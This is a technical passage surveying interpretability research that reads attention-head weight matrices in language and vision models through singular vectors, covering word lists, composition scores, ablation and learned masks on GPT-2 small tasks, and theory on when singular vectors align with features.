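A stronger test is to find out what a head does on text and then check whether its word lists agree. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) examined the write directions of heads that were especially active on particular kinds of text. Some heads active on non-English text promoted tokens from several languages and avoided English ones. Heads active on code promoted technology words in general, including "iOS" and "iPhone". In these cases, the weights and the behaviour matched in broad topic. *Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023) also found topic-specific heads in the deeper layers of GPT-2 small.

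Campregher and colleagues got more mixed results with their prompts that state a falsehood and then ask for the fact. They sorted the prompts by type of answer, measured each head's effect on each type, and read the singular vectors of six heads in Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads.

| Head | Measured effect | Word lists |
|---|---|---|
| 20.18 | Favours the fact, except for organisations | Places and languages |
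| 21.7 | Favours the fact for organisations | Food, clothing and hobbies |
| 15.17 | Favours the false statement in general | Mostly grammatical words |
| 16.17 | Favours the false statement for organisations | Hard to interpret, no geography |
| 19.31 | Favours the false statement, except for organisations | Some US geography, some materials |
| 24.5 | Favours the false statement for places and the fact for languages | English-speaking Commonwealth countries |

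The lists fit head 20.18 well, and heads 19.31 and 24.5 to some extent. They don't fit either of the two heads that mainly affect answers about organisations. Campregher and colleagues took the lists as further support for the view that heads specialise in subjects, but six heads read by eye, without a comparison group, are weak evidence. The prompts were also mostly about places, languages, organisations and people, so a head with lists about food might have a clear role on recipes that this dataset wouldn't reveal.

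The strongest copying head, 15.17, had no obvious topic. A head that copies whatever it attends to wouldn't be expected to specialise in one, so a lack of themes in a head's lists isn't evidence against copying.

Themes in the write directions alone aren't evidence of copying either. A component with dog words at one end of its list may copy, relabel or suppress, depending on what it reads. To find out which, one also has to list the words for v_i and track which end of v_i goes with which end of u_i.

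### Reading a direction from text

Cho and colleagues interpreted directions by finding text that activates them. This method doesn't use the unembedding, so in principle it works just as well in early layers. They ran 5 million tokens through the model and measured how far each token's residual stream vector lay along a direction. They then used a language model to describe what the 16 strongest examples had in common.

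To test a description, Cho and colleagues used it to predict which of 28 examples activated the direction. Eight did, and the other 20 were random examples that didn't. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the proportion of positive predictions that are correct with the proportion of activating examples found, and has a maximum of 1. They give 0.143 as the score for random prediction, but a better baseline is 0.44, the score for predicting that all 28 examples activate the direction.

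The study includes ten language models, but it interpreted only the heads in Llama 3.2 1B and a random 20% of the heads in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. For each head, it took the top three directions on each side of the QK and OV matrices and counted the two ends of each as separate directions, which gave 12,288 directions in Llama 3.2 1B.

Head 11.25 is a clear example. One end of its strongest OV read direction responds to Christmas and related holidays, with a score of 0.93. One end of the second strongest responds to pumpkin spice and Halloween, with a score of 0.96. These two directions suggest that the head is for seasonal holidays, but others in the head concern locations. Many directions in the model scored zero. Cho and colleagues suggest that some of these have abstract functions that their method misses because it relies on what the text literally contains.

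They also warn that a high score doesn't make a direction meaningful, since earlier work had produced plausible descriptions of random directions. As a causal test, they removed the second component of head 11.25's QK matrix, which links words such as "pumpkin" to seasonal events. The head's attention from "pumpkin" to words for those events weakened, as the description predicted. This supports the description of the QK component, but the test left the OV matrix unchanged.

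### When the axes are arbitrary

A commenter on the GPT-2 medium work raised a more basic objection, that equal singular values fix only the plane their directions span. If two components share the value σ, together they contribute

σ (u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ)

Now rotate both pairs of directions by the same angle θ:

u_1′ = cos θ · u_1 + sin θ · u_2

u_2′ = −sin θ · u_1 + cos θ · u_2

and do the same for v_1 and v_2. In the new sum, the terms with u_1 v_2ᵀ and u_2 v_1ᵀ cancel. The other two terms each have the coefficient cos² θ + sin² θ, which is 1. The matrix is the same as before, so both sets of directions are equally valid.

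But the word lists can change completely. Suppose a two-dimensional model has four tokens, with unembedding vectors (1, 0) for "fire", (0.9, 0.1) for "smoke", (0, 1) for "song" and (0.1, 0.9) for "piano". The table gives each token's score along two write directions, before and after a rotation by 45 degrees.

| Token | u_1 | u_2 | u_1′ | u_2′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fire | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
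| smoke | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.71 | −0.57 |
| song | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| piano | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

Before the rotation, one direction is about fire and the other about music. Afterwards, the first mixes the two topics, and the second has music at one end and fire at the other. This contrast comes only from the choice of axes, but a researcher could misread it as evidence that the model treats music and fire as opposites. Two unrelated topics can therefore share an axis, though this doesn't prove that the fire and ice component is an artefact.

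Singular values in trained models are almost never exactly equal, so a computer will return one definite answer. If they are close, though, a small change in the weights can produce a very different one. Take a block with rows (σ_1, ε) and (ε, σ_2), where ε is a small disturbance and all the singular values stay positive. The singular directions turn by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ = 2ε / (σ_1 − σ_2)

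How far a disturbance turns the singular directions depends more on the gap between the singular values than on their size. A disturbance of 0.05 turns the directions by 22.5 degrees when the values are 10.1 and 10, but by only 0.3 degrees when they are 20 and 10.

This makes the later components of a head the least reliable. Suppose a head has 64 singular values that fall exponentially from 10 to 1. The gap between the first two is about 0.36, but the gap between the last two is only about 0.04, so a disturbance of a given size can rotate the last directions much further than the first. A choice that doesn't affect the model's output, such as whether to fold the normalisation scales into the weights, might therefore change the word lists for the later components.

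The CLIP study gives some evidence that strong directions are stable. After fine-tuning on photographs of flowers, pets and birds, the model's write directions stayed similar to the originals. But the similarity measure weights each matched pair roughly by the fourth power of its singular value, so a component one-third as strong as the first gets about 1/81 of the weight. The result therefore provides little evidence about weak components.

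The themes in GPT-2 medium are some evidence against heavy mixing. If the axes of head 22.3 were arbitrary, its lists would probably combine topics such as dogs and rain, but these topics appear in separate lists. Head 22.10 is less informative because its third and fourth components both concern recordings, and its fifth and sixth both concern newspapers and reading. Rotating the axes within either pair might give equally coherent lists.

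One can also read the OV matrix without choosing axes. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) describes projecting the entire matrix onto pairs of tokens, which gives a score for how strongly attending to one token promotes another. Rotating the singular vectors within a group of equal singular values doesn't change these scores. The scores are much harder to summarise than 64 word lists, but they connect each input to an output, which a list of write directions doesn't.

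### More features than directions

An OV matrix of rank 64 has at most 64 singular write directions, or 128 if the two signs of each are counted separately. A head may handle more features than this, because models can store features in superposition, as directions that aren't orthogonal to one another. Singular vectors are always orthogonal, so they can't match all of these features at once.

Singular vectors can misrepresent the features a head copies, even when there are only three features in a plane. Suppose the features are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the head copies each with strength 1. The resulting matrix has two singular values of 1.5. Because this spectrum is flat, any pair of perpendicular axes in the plane is a valid set of singular vectors. If the first axis points along the first feature, the second and third features fall on opposite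 sides of the second axis. The decomposition then makes those two features look like opposites, although the head copies all three equally.

The commenters suggested methods such as sparse coding, which can find more directions than the matrix has dimensions. The CLIP study partly addresses the problem by describing each direction as a mixture of several concepts, but it still starts from the singular vectors. That can be the right place to start in some cases, since *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) argues that singular vectors match features under certain conditions, up to the dimension of the head. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that one singular vector may respond to several features and one feature may be spread across several vectors.

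### Readable directions and useful ones

A readable direction may have little influence on what the model does. The head may rarely attend to tokens that lie along its read direction, or later layers may cancel what it writes. The CLIP study tested this on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds. GPT-5-mini rated how closely each component's concepts related to backgrounds or locations, and the study set the singular values of the related components to zero.

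| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random components removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background components removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The random control makes this much stronger evidence than a list of readable descriptions alone. The descriptions picked out components that made the model rely on the background. But removing whole heads, chosen with an older method that describes each head by its activity on images, achieved most of the same improvement. Working with single components was better by 0.9 percentage points overall and 2.6 on the worst group.

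Other edits had smaller effects. To stop CLIP from retrieving violent or sexual material, the study removed or reversed the components whose descriptions were related to such content. When the query was an unsafe caption, the matching safe image appeared in the model's top ten results 29.5% of the time, up from 29.3% before the edit. When the query was an unsafe image, the matching safe caption appeared in the top ten 40.4% of the time, up from 38.9%. Either the descriptions missed many of the relevant components, or the model has other ways of representing this content. Readable components are sometimes useful for changing a model, but a description alone isn't enough to predict how large the effect will be.

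### What concentration adds

A concentrated spectrum can make these readings more reliable. If the first singular value is well above the second, small changes in the weights hardly move the first pair of singular vectors, so it makes sense to interpret them. This gap matters more than the overall concentration. A head with singular values of 10, 9.99, 0.1 and 0.1 is highly concentrated, but small changes in the weights can mix its first two pairs of singular vectors.

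A well-defined direction can still have a complicated role, such as representing different topics at its two ends, responding to several features, or mainly separating common words from rare ones. A head that copies 64 dimensions of its input with equal strength is simple but has no well-defined directions, so any word lists from its singular vectors depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

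## Removing, scaling and masking single directions

Showing that a model uses a component requires changing the component and measuring the effect, since a readable list of words isn't enough evidence. Two studies did this in GPT-2 small, mostly on the IOI task. Merullo and colleagues chose single components from the weights, then removed or scaled them. *Beyond Components* trained a mask to find which components a task needs. In both studies, some of the components that mattered most had fairly small singular values.

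### Composition scores for single components

Merullo and colleagues began with heads already known to communicate. In the IOI circuit, the inhibition heads write a signal at the last position that changes the queries of name mover 9.9, and therefore which name it attends to. Merullo and colleagues asked whether this signal is visible in the weights.

They started from the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues had introduced to measure how strongly a later head can respond to what an earlier head writes:

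C = ‖R W‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

Here W is the earlier head's OV matrix, R is the matrix through which the later head reads, and ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm. R is the later head's QK matrix if the signal affects that head's keys, the transpose of its QK matrix if the signal affects its queries, and its OV matrix if the signal affects its values.

For whole heads the score was too noisy to be useful. Pairs of heads that were known to communicate didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues therefore scored each component separately, with W = σ_i u_i v_iᵀ. The singular value then appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, which leaves

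C_i = ‖R u_i‖ / ‖R‖

So a weak component can score as high as a strong one, because only its write direction matters.

The signal was now much clearer. Component 8.6.2 scored five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6. If the 64 scores were normally distributed, the highest would typically be about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. The other inhibition heads also each had a single component that stood out. This is some evidence that the singular vectors are meaningful axes in these heads, since an arbitrary rotation would have spread the signal over several components.

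The whole-head score misses such a component because it is an average. The read directions are perpendicular, so the squared scores combine as

C² = Σ q_i C_i²

where q_i is the component's share of the squared singular values. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, derives a more general version that also splits the reading matrix into its singular directions. Wang also proves that if the two heads had random orientations, the expected value of C² would be exactly one divided by the width of the residual stream, whatever the singular values. In GPT-2 small, that makes the chance level of C about 0.036.

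Suppose one component scores 0.2, more than five times the chance level, and the other 63 are at chance. If all the singular values are equal, the whole head scores 0.044, about 20% above chance. If one singular value is 10, the other 63 are 1, and the component that scores 0.2 is one of the weak ones, the head scores 0.039, about 9% above chance. A concentrated spectrum can therefore hide a connection through a weak component in the whole-head score.

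Whole-head scores are still useful. Merullo and colleagues found no component that stood out in the connection from previous-token head 4.11 to the keys of induction head 5.5. But when Wang ranked heads by the whole-matrix score, 4.11 came first among the heads that feed the keys of every induction head in GPT-2 small. The results may differ partly because this signal is spread over many components, so splitting the matrix doesn't help.

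Wang's analysis suggests another reason for the noise. About 47% of head pairs in GPT-2 small score at least two standard deviations above chance, so such a score doesn't single out a pair. Wang instead compares each pair with others of the same kind that are the same number of layers apart, which leaves 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections.

The method also worked for a connection through values. Duplicate-token head 3.0 feeds inhibition head 7.9 mainly through two components, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2. On long sequences of random tokens, these two directions separated repeated tokens well from the others.

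### Zeroing one singular value

To test whether GPT-2 small uses these components, Merullo and colleagues removed them one at a time:

1. Decompose the head's OV matrix as U Σ Vᵀ.
2. Set one singular value to zero, which gives Σ′.
3. Rebuild the factors as W_O = U √Σ′ and W_V = √Σ′ Vᵀ.
4. Run the edited model on IOI sentences.

The new product lacks one component and is otherwise unchanged. The rebuilt factors differ from the originals, but this affects the head's output only through the value bias. That bias uses the head's old internal coordinates, so one has to move its constant output, W_O b_V, into the layer's output bias before rebuilding the factors.

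An inhibition score measures the effect. It is name mover 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first occurrence of the repeated name. A score of 1 means all the head's attention goes to the correct name, 0 means it attends to both equally, and −1 means all its attention goes to the wrong one. The unedited model averages about 0.7.

Removing the component with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7–14%, except in head 7.3, where it had little effect. These drops are modest, but each edit removed only one of a head's 64 components and left the other three inhibition heads intact.

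Another experiment kept only one component in each inhibition head and removed the rest.

| Component kept in each inhibition head | Average inhibition score |
|---|---|
| All of them (unedited model) | 0.7 |
| The one with the highest composition score | 0.3 |
| The one with the largest singular value | 0.04 |

In these four heads, the component with the largest singular value preserved only about 6% of the signal, while the one with the highest composition score preserved about 43%. A low-rank approximation that kept only the component with the largest singular value in each head would have removed nearly all of the inhibition.

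Even the better choice lost more than half the signal, so other components contribute too. A comparison with a randomly chosen component from each head would help, because 0.04 might be typical of any component outside the channel. Still, the result is direct evidence that a head's largest singular value can belong to a component that plays almost no part in the head's best-known function.

### A high score with a different function

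A high composition score doesn't identify a component's function either. Merullo and colleagues looked for other components that could affect name mover 9.9 and found the highest score of all in 8.3.0, the strongest component of a head outside the known circuit. Removing that component lowered the inhibition score by less than 0.01.

Head 8.3 seems to attend to words that fit what comes next. In text such as "I saw the book. I am reading the", it gave about 35% of its attention to the noun when the noun suited the verb, and about 5% when it didn't. Merullo and colleagues suspected that the head's output directs 9.9 to the words relevant enough to copy. To test this, they added the write direction of 8.3.0, multiplied by −1,000, to the residual stream. On average, 9.9's attention to the words 8.3 had picked out rose only from 9% to 12%, and the effect was inconsistent across examples.

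The composition score helps researchers choose which heads to investigate. It shows that one head could influence another, but finding out what the signal between them means requires experiments on text.

### Steering attention with one number

Each component of an inhibition head writes along a single line, so one number describes its output at a given position. Merullo and colleagues studied what this number means by replacing the entire output of head 8.10 with the write direction of component 8.10.1, scaled by a number they chose. The replacement doesn't depend on what 8.10 attends to, so it contains no information about the names in the sentence.

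The experiment used 200 IOI sentences, half with the correct name first and half with the repeated name first. Lowering the number made name mover 9.9 attend less to the first name, and raising it made the head attend less to the second. Lowering it therefore improved the inhibition score when the repeated name came first and worsened it when the correct name did. Changing components outside the channel or in randomly chosen heads didn't have this effect.

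The number therefore represents a position, roughly "avoid the first name" or "avoid the second", and contains neither name. This agrees with the finding by Wang, Variengien and colleagues that inhibition heads mostly encode the position of the repeated name, and it also shows that a single direction is enough to convey that position. Inhibition heads score 0% on the copying test, while head 9.9 scores 100%, so a head can carry out much of a task through one component without copying anything.

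Changing the residual stream along a chosen direction can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, so a large effect on the output doesn't prove that the direction matters in ordinary operation. Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this problem on the IOI task and proposed a stricter test, which takes a vector's value along a direction from one sentence and inserts it into a closely matched one. The test measures how much of the model's preference for the correct name disappears and how often the model switches to the other name.

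| Direction | Preference lost | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Makelov and colleagues' baseline | −8% | 0% |
| Inhibition components found from the weights | 97.5% | 35% |
| Direction trained for this test | 111.5% | 45.1% |

A value above 100% means the average preference reversed. The inhibition components came close to a direction optimised for the test, although Merullo and colleagues had found them from the weights. This makes it more likely that they are part of the mechanism the model normally uses.

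### Lists with more than two items

A model needs only one number to choose between two names, but more for longer lists. Merullo and colleagues created a task whose prompt lists several objects to buy, then mentions all but one in a different order, and the model has to name the missing object. GPT-2 small does worse as the list grows and tends to choose the last object whether or not that is correct.

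Scaling one inhibition component could make head 9.9 attend to the first or the last object, but not to every object in between. The researchers then varied three components together: 7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.6.10. They tried values from −100 to 100 in steps of 10 for each, a total of 9,261 combinations, and recorded which object head 9.9 attended to most. The three-dimensional space divided into wedge-shaped regions, one for each position in the list. With about nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up.

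Setting the three components to the region for the correct object raised accuracy from 64% to 86% on lists of three objects. On lists of eight, accuracy rose to about 51%, roughly what the unedited model achieves with four. Choosing the region requires knowing the correct object's position, so this isn't a practical way to improve the model. But it shows that these components influence which object the model selects, and the limited room in the space may partly explain why the model struggles with long lists.

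None of the three components is the strongest in its head; they rank seventh, third and eleventh by singular value. Head 8.6 has two components in the group, so the number of components a head uses can depend on the task. A measure such as effective rank gives one value for the head regardless of the task.

On ordinary web text, the inhibition heads were most active in lists and other places where repetition is undesirable. They often attended from a comma to items already mentioned. This suggests the mechanism isn't specific to sentences about John and Mary.

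### Learning which directions a task needs

Merullo and colleagues relied on a circuit that others had already mapped, but the method in *Beyond Components* needs only a task and a set of prompts. It decomposes the QK and OV matrices of every head in GPT-2 small, along with the two matrices in every MLP, and gives each singular direction a mask value m_i between 0 and 1. Training changes only the mask values, not the model's weights.

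A mask of zero could simply delete a component, but this would give later layers inputs unlike anything they received in training. For the OV and MLP matrices, the method instead replaces what the component reads with what it would have read from a corrupted prompt, which is a slightly altered version with a different correct answer. In the notation used for heads above, the output of an OV matrix becomes

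Σ σ_i [m_i v_iᵀ x + (1 − m_i) v_iᵀ x̃] u_i

where x is the head's attention-weighted input and x̃ is the corresponding input from the corrupted prompt. (The study also appends a constant to each input to account for biases.) When m_i is 1, the component works normally. When it is 0, the component still writes to the residual stream, but what it writes comes from the wrong prompt.

QK directions have no such replacement, so a mask of zero removes them. Mixing clean and corrupted attention scores inside one softmax could produce misleading attention patterns.

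Training minimises

KL(p ‖ p_m) + λ Σ m_i

where p is the full model's distribution over next tokens and p_m is the masked model's. The KL divergence measures how far the two distributions differ, and is zero if they are identical. The second term penalises every direction that stays active. With the study's λ of 0.00015, keeping a direction fully active adds 0.00015 to the loss, so it is worthwhile only if the direction reduces the divergence by at least that much.

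Besides IOI, the study used a pronoun task, with prompts such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't", and Greater-Than, in which the model completes a sentence such as "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a later year. The IOI mask was trained on 1,000 examples and tested on another 1,000.

| Task | Directions masked out | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full model | Exact match |
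|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-Than | 95.2% | 0.23 | not reported | 0.33 |
| Pronouns | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

The pronoun results are the strongest. On IOI, the masked model loses nine percentage points of accuracy. The full model's 79% is far below the 99.3% that Wang, Variengien and colleagues found, probably because the criterion here is stricter. They only required the correct name to be more likely than the wrong one.

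The Greater-Than result is harder to judge because many years are correct in this task. An exact match of 0.33 suggests that the masked model usually gives a different answer from the full model, but that answer might still be right. Without an accuracy figure, one can't tell whether the selected directions preserve the comparison of years or only the general form of the answer.

The selected sets are larger than the percentages suggest. The matrices have 37,020 nonzero singular values in total, so the IOI mask keeps about 3,200 directions, the Greater-Than mask about 1,800 and the pronoun mask about 1,200. The study also reports that 98.7% of directions are inactive on IOI, but that figure includes singular values that are zero because of the matrices' shapes. The 91.3% figure is more meaningful because it excludes them.

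### Strong directions that a task doesn't need

*Beyond Components* reports that its method reproduces the model's behaviour much better with the learned directions than with the largest singular directions or random ones. This would be the study's most important result for judging spectral concentration, because it would mean that a task can depend on few directions without depending on the strongest. But neither the main text nor the appendix it cites gives numbers for the comparison.

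In one clear example from the study, the learned mask for component 11.7.0 is almost exactly zero on the pronoun task, although the component looks ideal for that task. Its singular value of 22.07 is more than twice that of any other component in the table below, and its word list consists of feminine pronouns such as "herself" and "her".

This is because the component's reading is nearly the same for masculine and feminine prompts. The table compares this component with three others. The second-to-last column shows the difference between the two readings multiplied by the singular value, which is how much the component's output changes between the two kinds of prompt.

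| Component | Singular value | Reading, "he" prompts | Reading, "she" prompts | Change in output | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.7.0 | 22.07 | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.42 | 0.00001 |
| 10.9.0 | 9.15 | −0.273 | 0.652 | 8.46 | 1.00 |
| 9.7.1 | 8.87 | 0.115 | −0.453 | 5.04 | 1.00 |
| 6.3.30 | 4.64 | −0.196 | −0.114 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The output of direction 10.9.0 changes about 20 times as much as that of 11.7.0, although 10.9.0's singular value is less than half as large. Some of 11.7.0's singular value may come from biases, since the decomposed matrix includes them and the direction's reading hardly varies.

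The model may still need a component whose mask is near zero. On both kinds of prompt, 11.7.0 writes a vector of length about 17, which may help make pronouns likely in general. Replacing its input with one from a corrupted prompt leaves that contribution almost unchanged, so the mask can drop to zero without harming the model's predictions. The method finds directions that carry the difference between a prompt and its corrupted version, so it misses components that do the same useful thing on both.

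The size of the change in output doesn't determine the mask either. Component 6.3.30 has a mask of 1, although its output changes slightly less than that of 11.7.0. Component 6.3.30 is in layer 6, so five later layers can use or amplify the change, while head 11.7 is in the last layer.

### Concentration of weight and concentration of function

These results show the difference between concentration in a head's weights, where a few singular values are much larger than the rest, and concentration in its function, where a few components account for most of the head's effect on a task.

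Suppose x and x̃ are a head's inputs on two prompts that need different answers, and r is a direction that some later part of the model reads. The change that the head causes along r is

Σ σ_i · v_iᵀ(x − x̃) · rᵀu_i

A component matters only if three factors are all large enough: its strength, given by the singular value σ_i; how much the two inputs differ along its read direction; and how well its write direction matches what the later part of the model reads. The spectrum contains only the singular values.

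Component 11.7.0 has a large σ_i, but the inputs hardly differ along its read direction. In the inhibition heads, the components with the largest σ_i seem to have inputs that vary little along their read directions, write directions that later heads read weakly, or both. Component 8.6.2, however, has an unusually high composition score, which means that name mover 9.9 reads its write direction strongly.

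A head with a flat spectrum can therefore still perform a task through one component, if the head's input varies with the answer only along that component's read direction. A head with a concentrated spectrum can also perform a task through its weak components. The same head can rely on few components for one task and many for another, as inhibition heads do with two names and with longer lists, even though its spectrum is the same for both.

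If two components are equal in the other two factors, the one with the larger singular value has more effect. A component with a singular value close to zero can't do much on normal inputs. The spectrum therefore puts an upper limit on each component's effect, but these limits are loose enough that the components with the largest singular values may not be the most important.

### The three directions of head 9.6

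*Beyond Components* examines name mover 9.6 in detail and argues that it performs several computations at once. The paper numbers the head's directions from one and describes three of them.

| Direction | Proposed role | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detects the first token of the text | 0.53 |
| 7 | Separates people from actions | 0.64 |
| 28 | Marks named people | 0.97 |

The appendix shows that all three directions belong to the QK matrix, so these roles describe what determines where the head attends. The scores come from the formula for attention between two tokens, and the table of mask values also labels the directions as QK. Because the head is known for copying names, the roles are easy to mistake for descriptions of what it writes. They don't show that 9.6's OV matrix has several functions or whether its OV spectrum is concentrated.

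Among the three QK directions, the strongest has the lowest mask value and direction 28 has the highest. Strength and importance are mismatched here too, but three directions chosen for their clear roles can't establish a general pattern.

The proposed roles fit the examples to varying degrees. Direction 7 clearly separates names (average score +3.52) from verbs such as "went" and "gave" (−4.44). Direction 28 gives names scores of 4.05 to 5.68 at their first mention, but only 2.07 to 3.69 at their second. It gives the word "and" 2.92 to 3.85, as much as or more than many repeated names. Direction 28 may therefore respond to words next to names in these sentences as well as to the names themselves.

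The evidence for some of the roles in other heads is also weak. In name mover 10.0, direction 20 supposedly favours the indirect object, but it gives that name the higher score in only 54–59% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

A direction with a clear role may still be unnecessary for the task. On Greater-Than, direction 26 of head 9.1's QK matrix gives its highest score to the crucial year token in 90.9% of prompts, but its mask is only 0.00003. Direction 59 does so in 81.8% of prompts and has a mask of 1. Several directions in this head pick out the same token, so the mask may discard one because others have the same effect.

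### Swapping "he" and "she"

The study's main causal experiment intervenes on OV directions. For each component that carries gender information, it replaces the component's value on a prompt with the average value for the opposite gender. It adds the resulting change directly to the residual stream after the last layer, where the model converts it into logits. The study repeats the experiment with the change multiplied by factors of up to 20.

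| Multiplier | "He" answers that became "she" | "She" answers that became "he" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

A multiplier of 1 gives these components the opposite signal at its natural strength. This has a strong effect on masculine prompts. On feminine prompts, it lowers the model's preference for "she" from 2.84 to 1.01 logits but rarely reverses it, so other parts of the model must also contribute to the answer.

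The results at higher multipliers are less informative, although the study presents near-complete reversal as evidence that the components are central to the task. These components write along directions that directly raise or lower pronoun logits, so adding enough of one just before the output would change the answer whether or not the model normally relies on it. At a multiplier of 20, the preference moves to about −42 logits on masculine prompts, far outside the range of the unedited model.

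This experiment and the steering of 8.10.1 show two different effects that a single OV component can have. The pronoun components raise the logits of particular words, while 8.10.1 changes where a later head attends. A component's singular value and its place in the spectrum don't indicate which of these effects it has.

### Limits and larger models

*Beyond Components* acknowledges several limitations. It decomposes each matrix separately, so it may miss functions that arise from interactions between heads. It assumes that singular directions are meaningful units, which examples support but which has no formal justification. The mask can weaken or preserve each direction but can't rotate it, so a function that runs along a mixture of 10 singular directions would appear to need all 10. The masks also don't fully establish each direction's causal role.

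Both studies depend mainly on GPT-2 small, and no one appears to have repeated their experiments on OV components in a large modern model. Merullo and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Pythia-160m, which is about the same size. Its inhibition head 6.6 communicates with name mover 9.5 mainly through one component, 6.6.2. Adding this component to earlier training checkpoints strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition.

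The method is hard to extend to many newer models because they encode position by rotating queries and keys, so no single QK matrix describes a head. Merullo and colleagues couldn't calculate composition scores for queries and keys in such models, although the scores for connections through values still work.

Independent work on the IOI circuit supports the general approach, but for QK matrices. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) expresses the inputs of GPT-2's heads in terms of the singular vectors of their QK matrices. Usually only a few of these directions contribute much to an attention score, so the score can be traced back to a small set of earlier heads. Changing the connections found this way generally affected the model's performance on the task. Cho and colleagues study singular vectors in models with up to 32 billion parameters, but the component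 they removed from head 11.25 of Llama 3.2 1B also came from a QK matrix.

The largest related experiment removed directions from the whole residual stream. Wang combined the weights of all the heads in a model to find ten directions that many of them share, then chose the two most closely associated with position. In six models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-6.9B, deleting these two directions at every layer removed 82–96% of the benefit that the models get from seeing a random sequence a second time. Deleting two random directions removed at most 3%.

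These directions aren't components of any one head's OV matrix, and Wang's method of combining the weights uses each head's four factors separately, so the result can depend on how the model happens to store them. Deleting the directions also makes the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. The loss rises by 1.6 in GPT-2 small, which multiplies perplexity by about 5, and by 8.6 in Pythia-6.9B, which multiplies it by more than 5,000. A model in that state can hardly predict text, so its failure to copy is weak evidence about whether the two directions serve copying in particular.

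## Small models in which the answer is known

Both studies of GPT-2 small assumed that singular directions are sensible units to remove or keep. Nobody can check this directly in a language model, because its true features are unknown. In a small artificial model, researchers can choose the features and what a head has to do with them, then compare the trained matrix with the right answer.

### A head with planted features

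*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* studies QK matrices in a small model whose features are known. Each token's vector is a sum of features, and each feature is a direction that is either absent or present with a random strength. The model is trained on two tasks at once. An autoencoder is trained to recover the feature strengths from the vector, which pushes the features apart because overlapping ones are easy to confuse. An attention head is trained to reproduce a target attention pattern, in which the score between two tokens rises when the attending token contains one chosen feature and the attended token contains another.

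The paper measures alignment as the cosine between a feature and a singular vector, ignoring the sign. A QK matrix reads from both tokens, so u_k and v_k are both read directions. u_k should match the feature in the attending token, and v_k should match the feature in the attended token.

In a model with 20 features in 10 dimensions and no attention head, the features formed 10 pairs with opposite directions. When the researchers added a head that had to respond to one pair of features, its QK matrix developed a single large singular value, with singular vectors along those two features. Both features also became perpendicular to all the others. In a larger model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to respond to 20 pairs, and all 40 features aligned with singular vectors. Pairs that mattered more to the target pattern had larger singular values. The features still aligned when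 the researchers changed the head size, the number of features or the random seed, and when features were present in only about 4% of tokens.

This is the best case for reading a spectrum as a list of functions, since each pair of features has its own component. The correspondence fails when a head has more pairs to handle than dimensions. With a head size of 5 and up to 10 pairs, the strong components still had one pair each, but the least important pairs all shared the weakest component, and the head couldn't distinguish them. Counting components would therefore give too few functions, and the missing ones would be in the tail of the spectrum.

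### When the theory predicts alignment

The paper's main theorem covers a head with one pair of interest, x_1 in the attending token and y_1 in the attended one. The best QK matrix is then

α (Σ_X⁻¹ x_1)(Σ_Y⁻¹ y_1)ᵀ

where α is a positive constant, Σ_X is the sum of x_i x_iᵀ over all the features in attending tokens, and Σ_Y is the same for attended tokens. The matrix has one component, but its singular vectors are corrected versions of the features. The correction reduces the response to other features that point in similar directions.

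Suppose attended tokens have two possible features, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the head should respond only to (1, 0). The head's singular vector is then (0.6, −0.8), which is perpendicular to the unwanted feature but 53 degrees away from the wanted one. Translating that singular vector into words would give a poor description of the feature the head detects. The correction disappears if the features are spread evenly over all directions, because Σ_X and Σ_Y are then multiples of the identity matrix.

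The theorem's proof assumes that the target attention pattern comes from a head that already has the matrix above, and shows only that no other matrix reproduces the pattern. For several pairs, the support comes mostly from the experiments. Another theorem helps explain the experimental results. If one pair is already aligned and overlap between features is penalized, the features of a second pair should become perpendicular to the first pair's, provided this doesn't worsen the attention pattern. In one training run, singular vectors and features aligned one pair at a time, starting with the most important.

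Real features are far from evenly spread. The paper measures the deviation on a scale where 0 is perfectly even, and proves that small deviations approximately preserve alignment. If both sets of features deviate equally, the bound is informative only for deviations up to about 0.11. In GPT-2 small, the deviation is between 10 and 55 for candidate features that another network extracted from the model's activations.

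The researchers therefore trained heads on fixed features with deviations of up to 50. The average cosine stayed above 0.75, even at deviations near GPT-2's maximum. But a random direction would already average about 0.61, because the measure takes the best match among 10 perpendicular singular vectors in a 10-dimensional space. The researchers also stretched the features along only one direction, while real features may be uneven in many.

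### A sign of alignment in real models

The paper's test for real models doesn't require knowing the features. If r is the attending token's vector and s the attended token's, their attention score is a sum over components:

Σ σ_k (r · u_k)(v_k · s)

If each feature of interest has its own component and only a few such features are present, only a few terms should be large, a pattern the paper calls sparse attention decomposition. Because the softmax depends on differences between scores, the test first subtracts the average vector of the other tokens from s.

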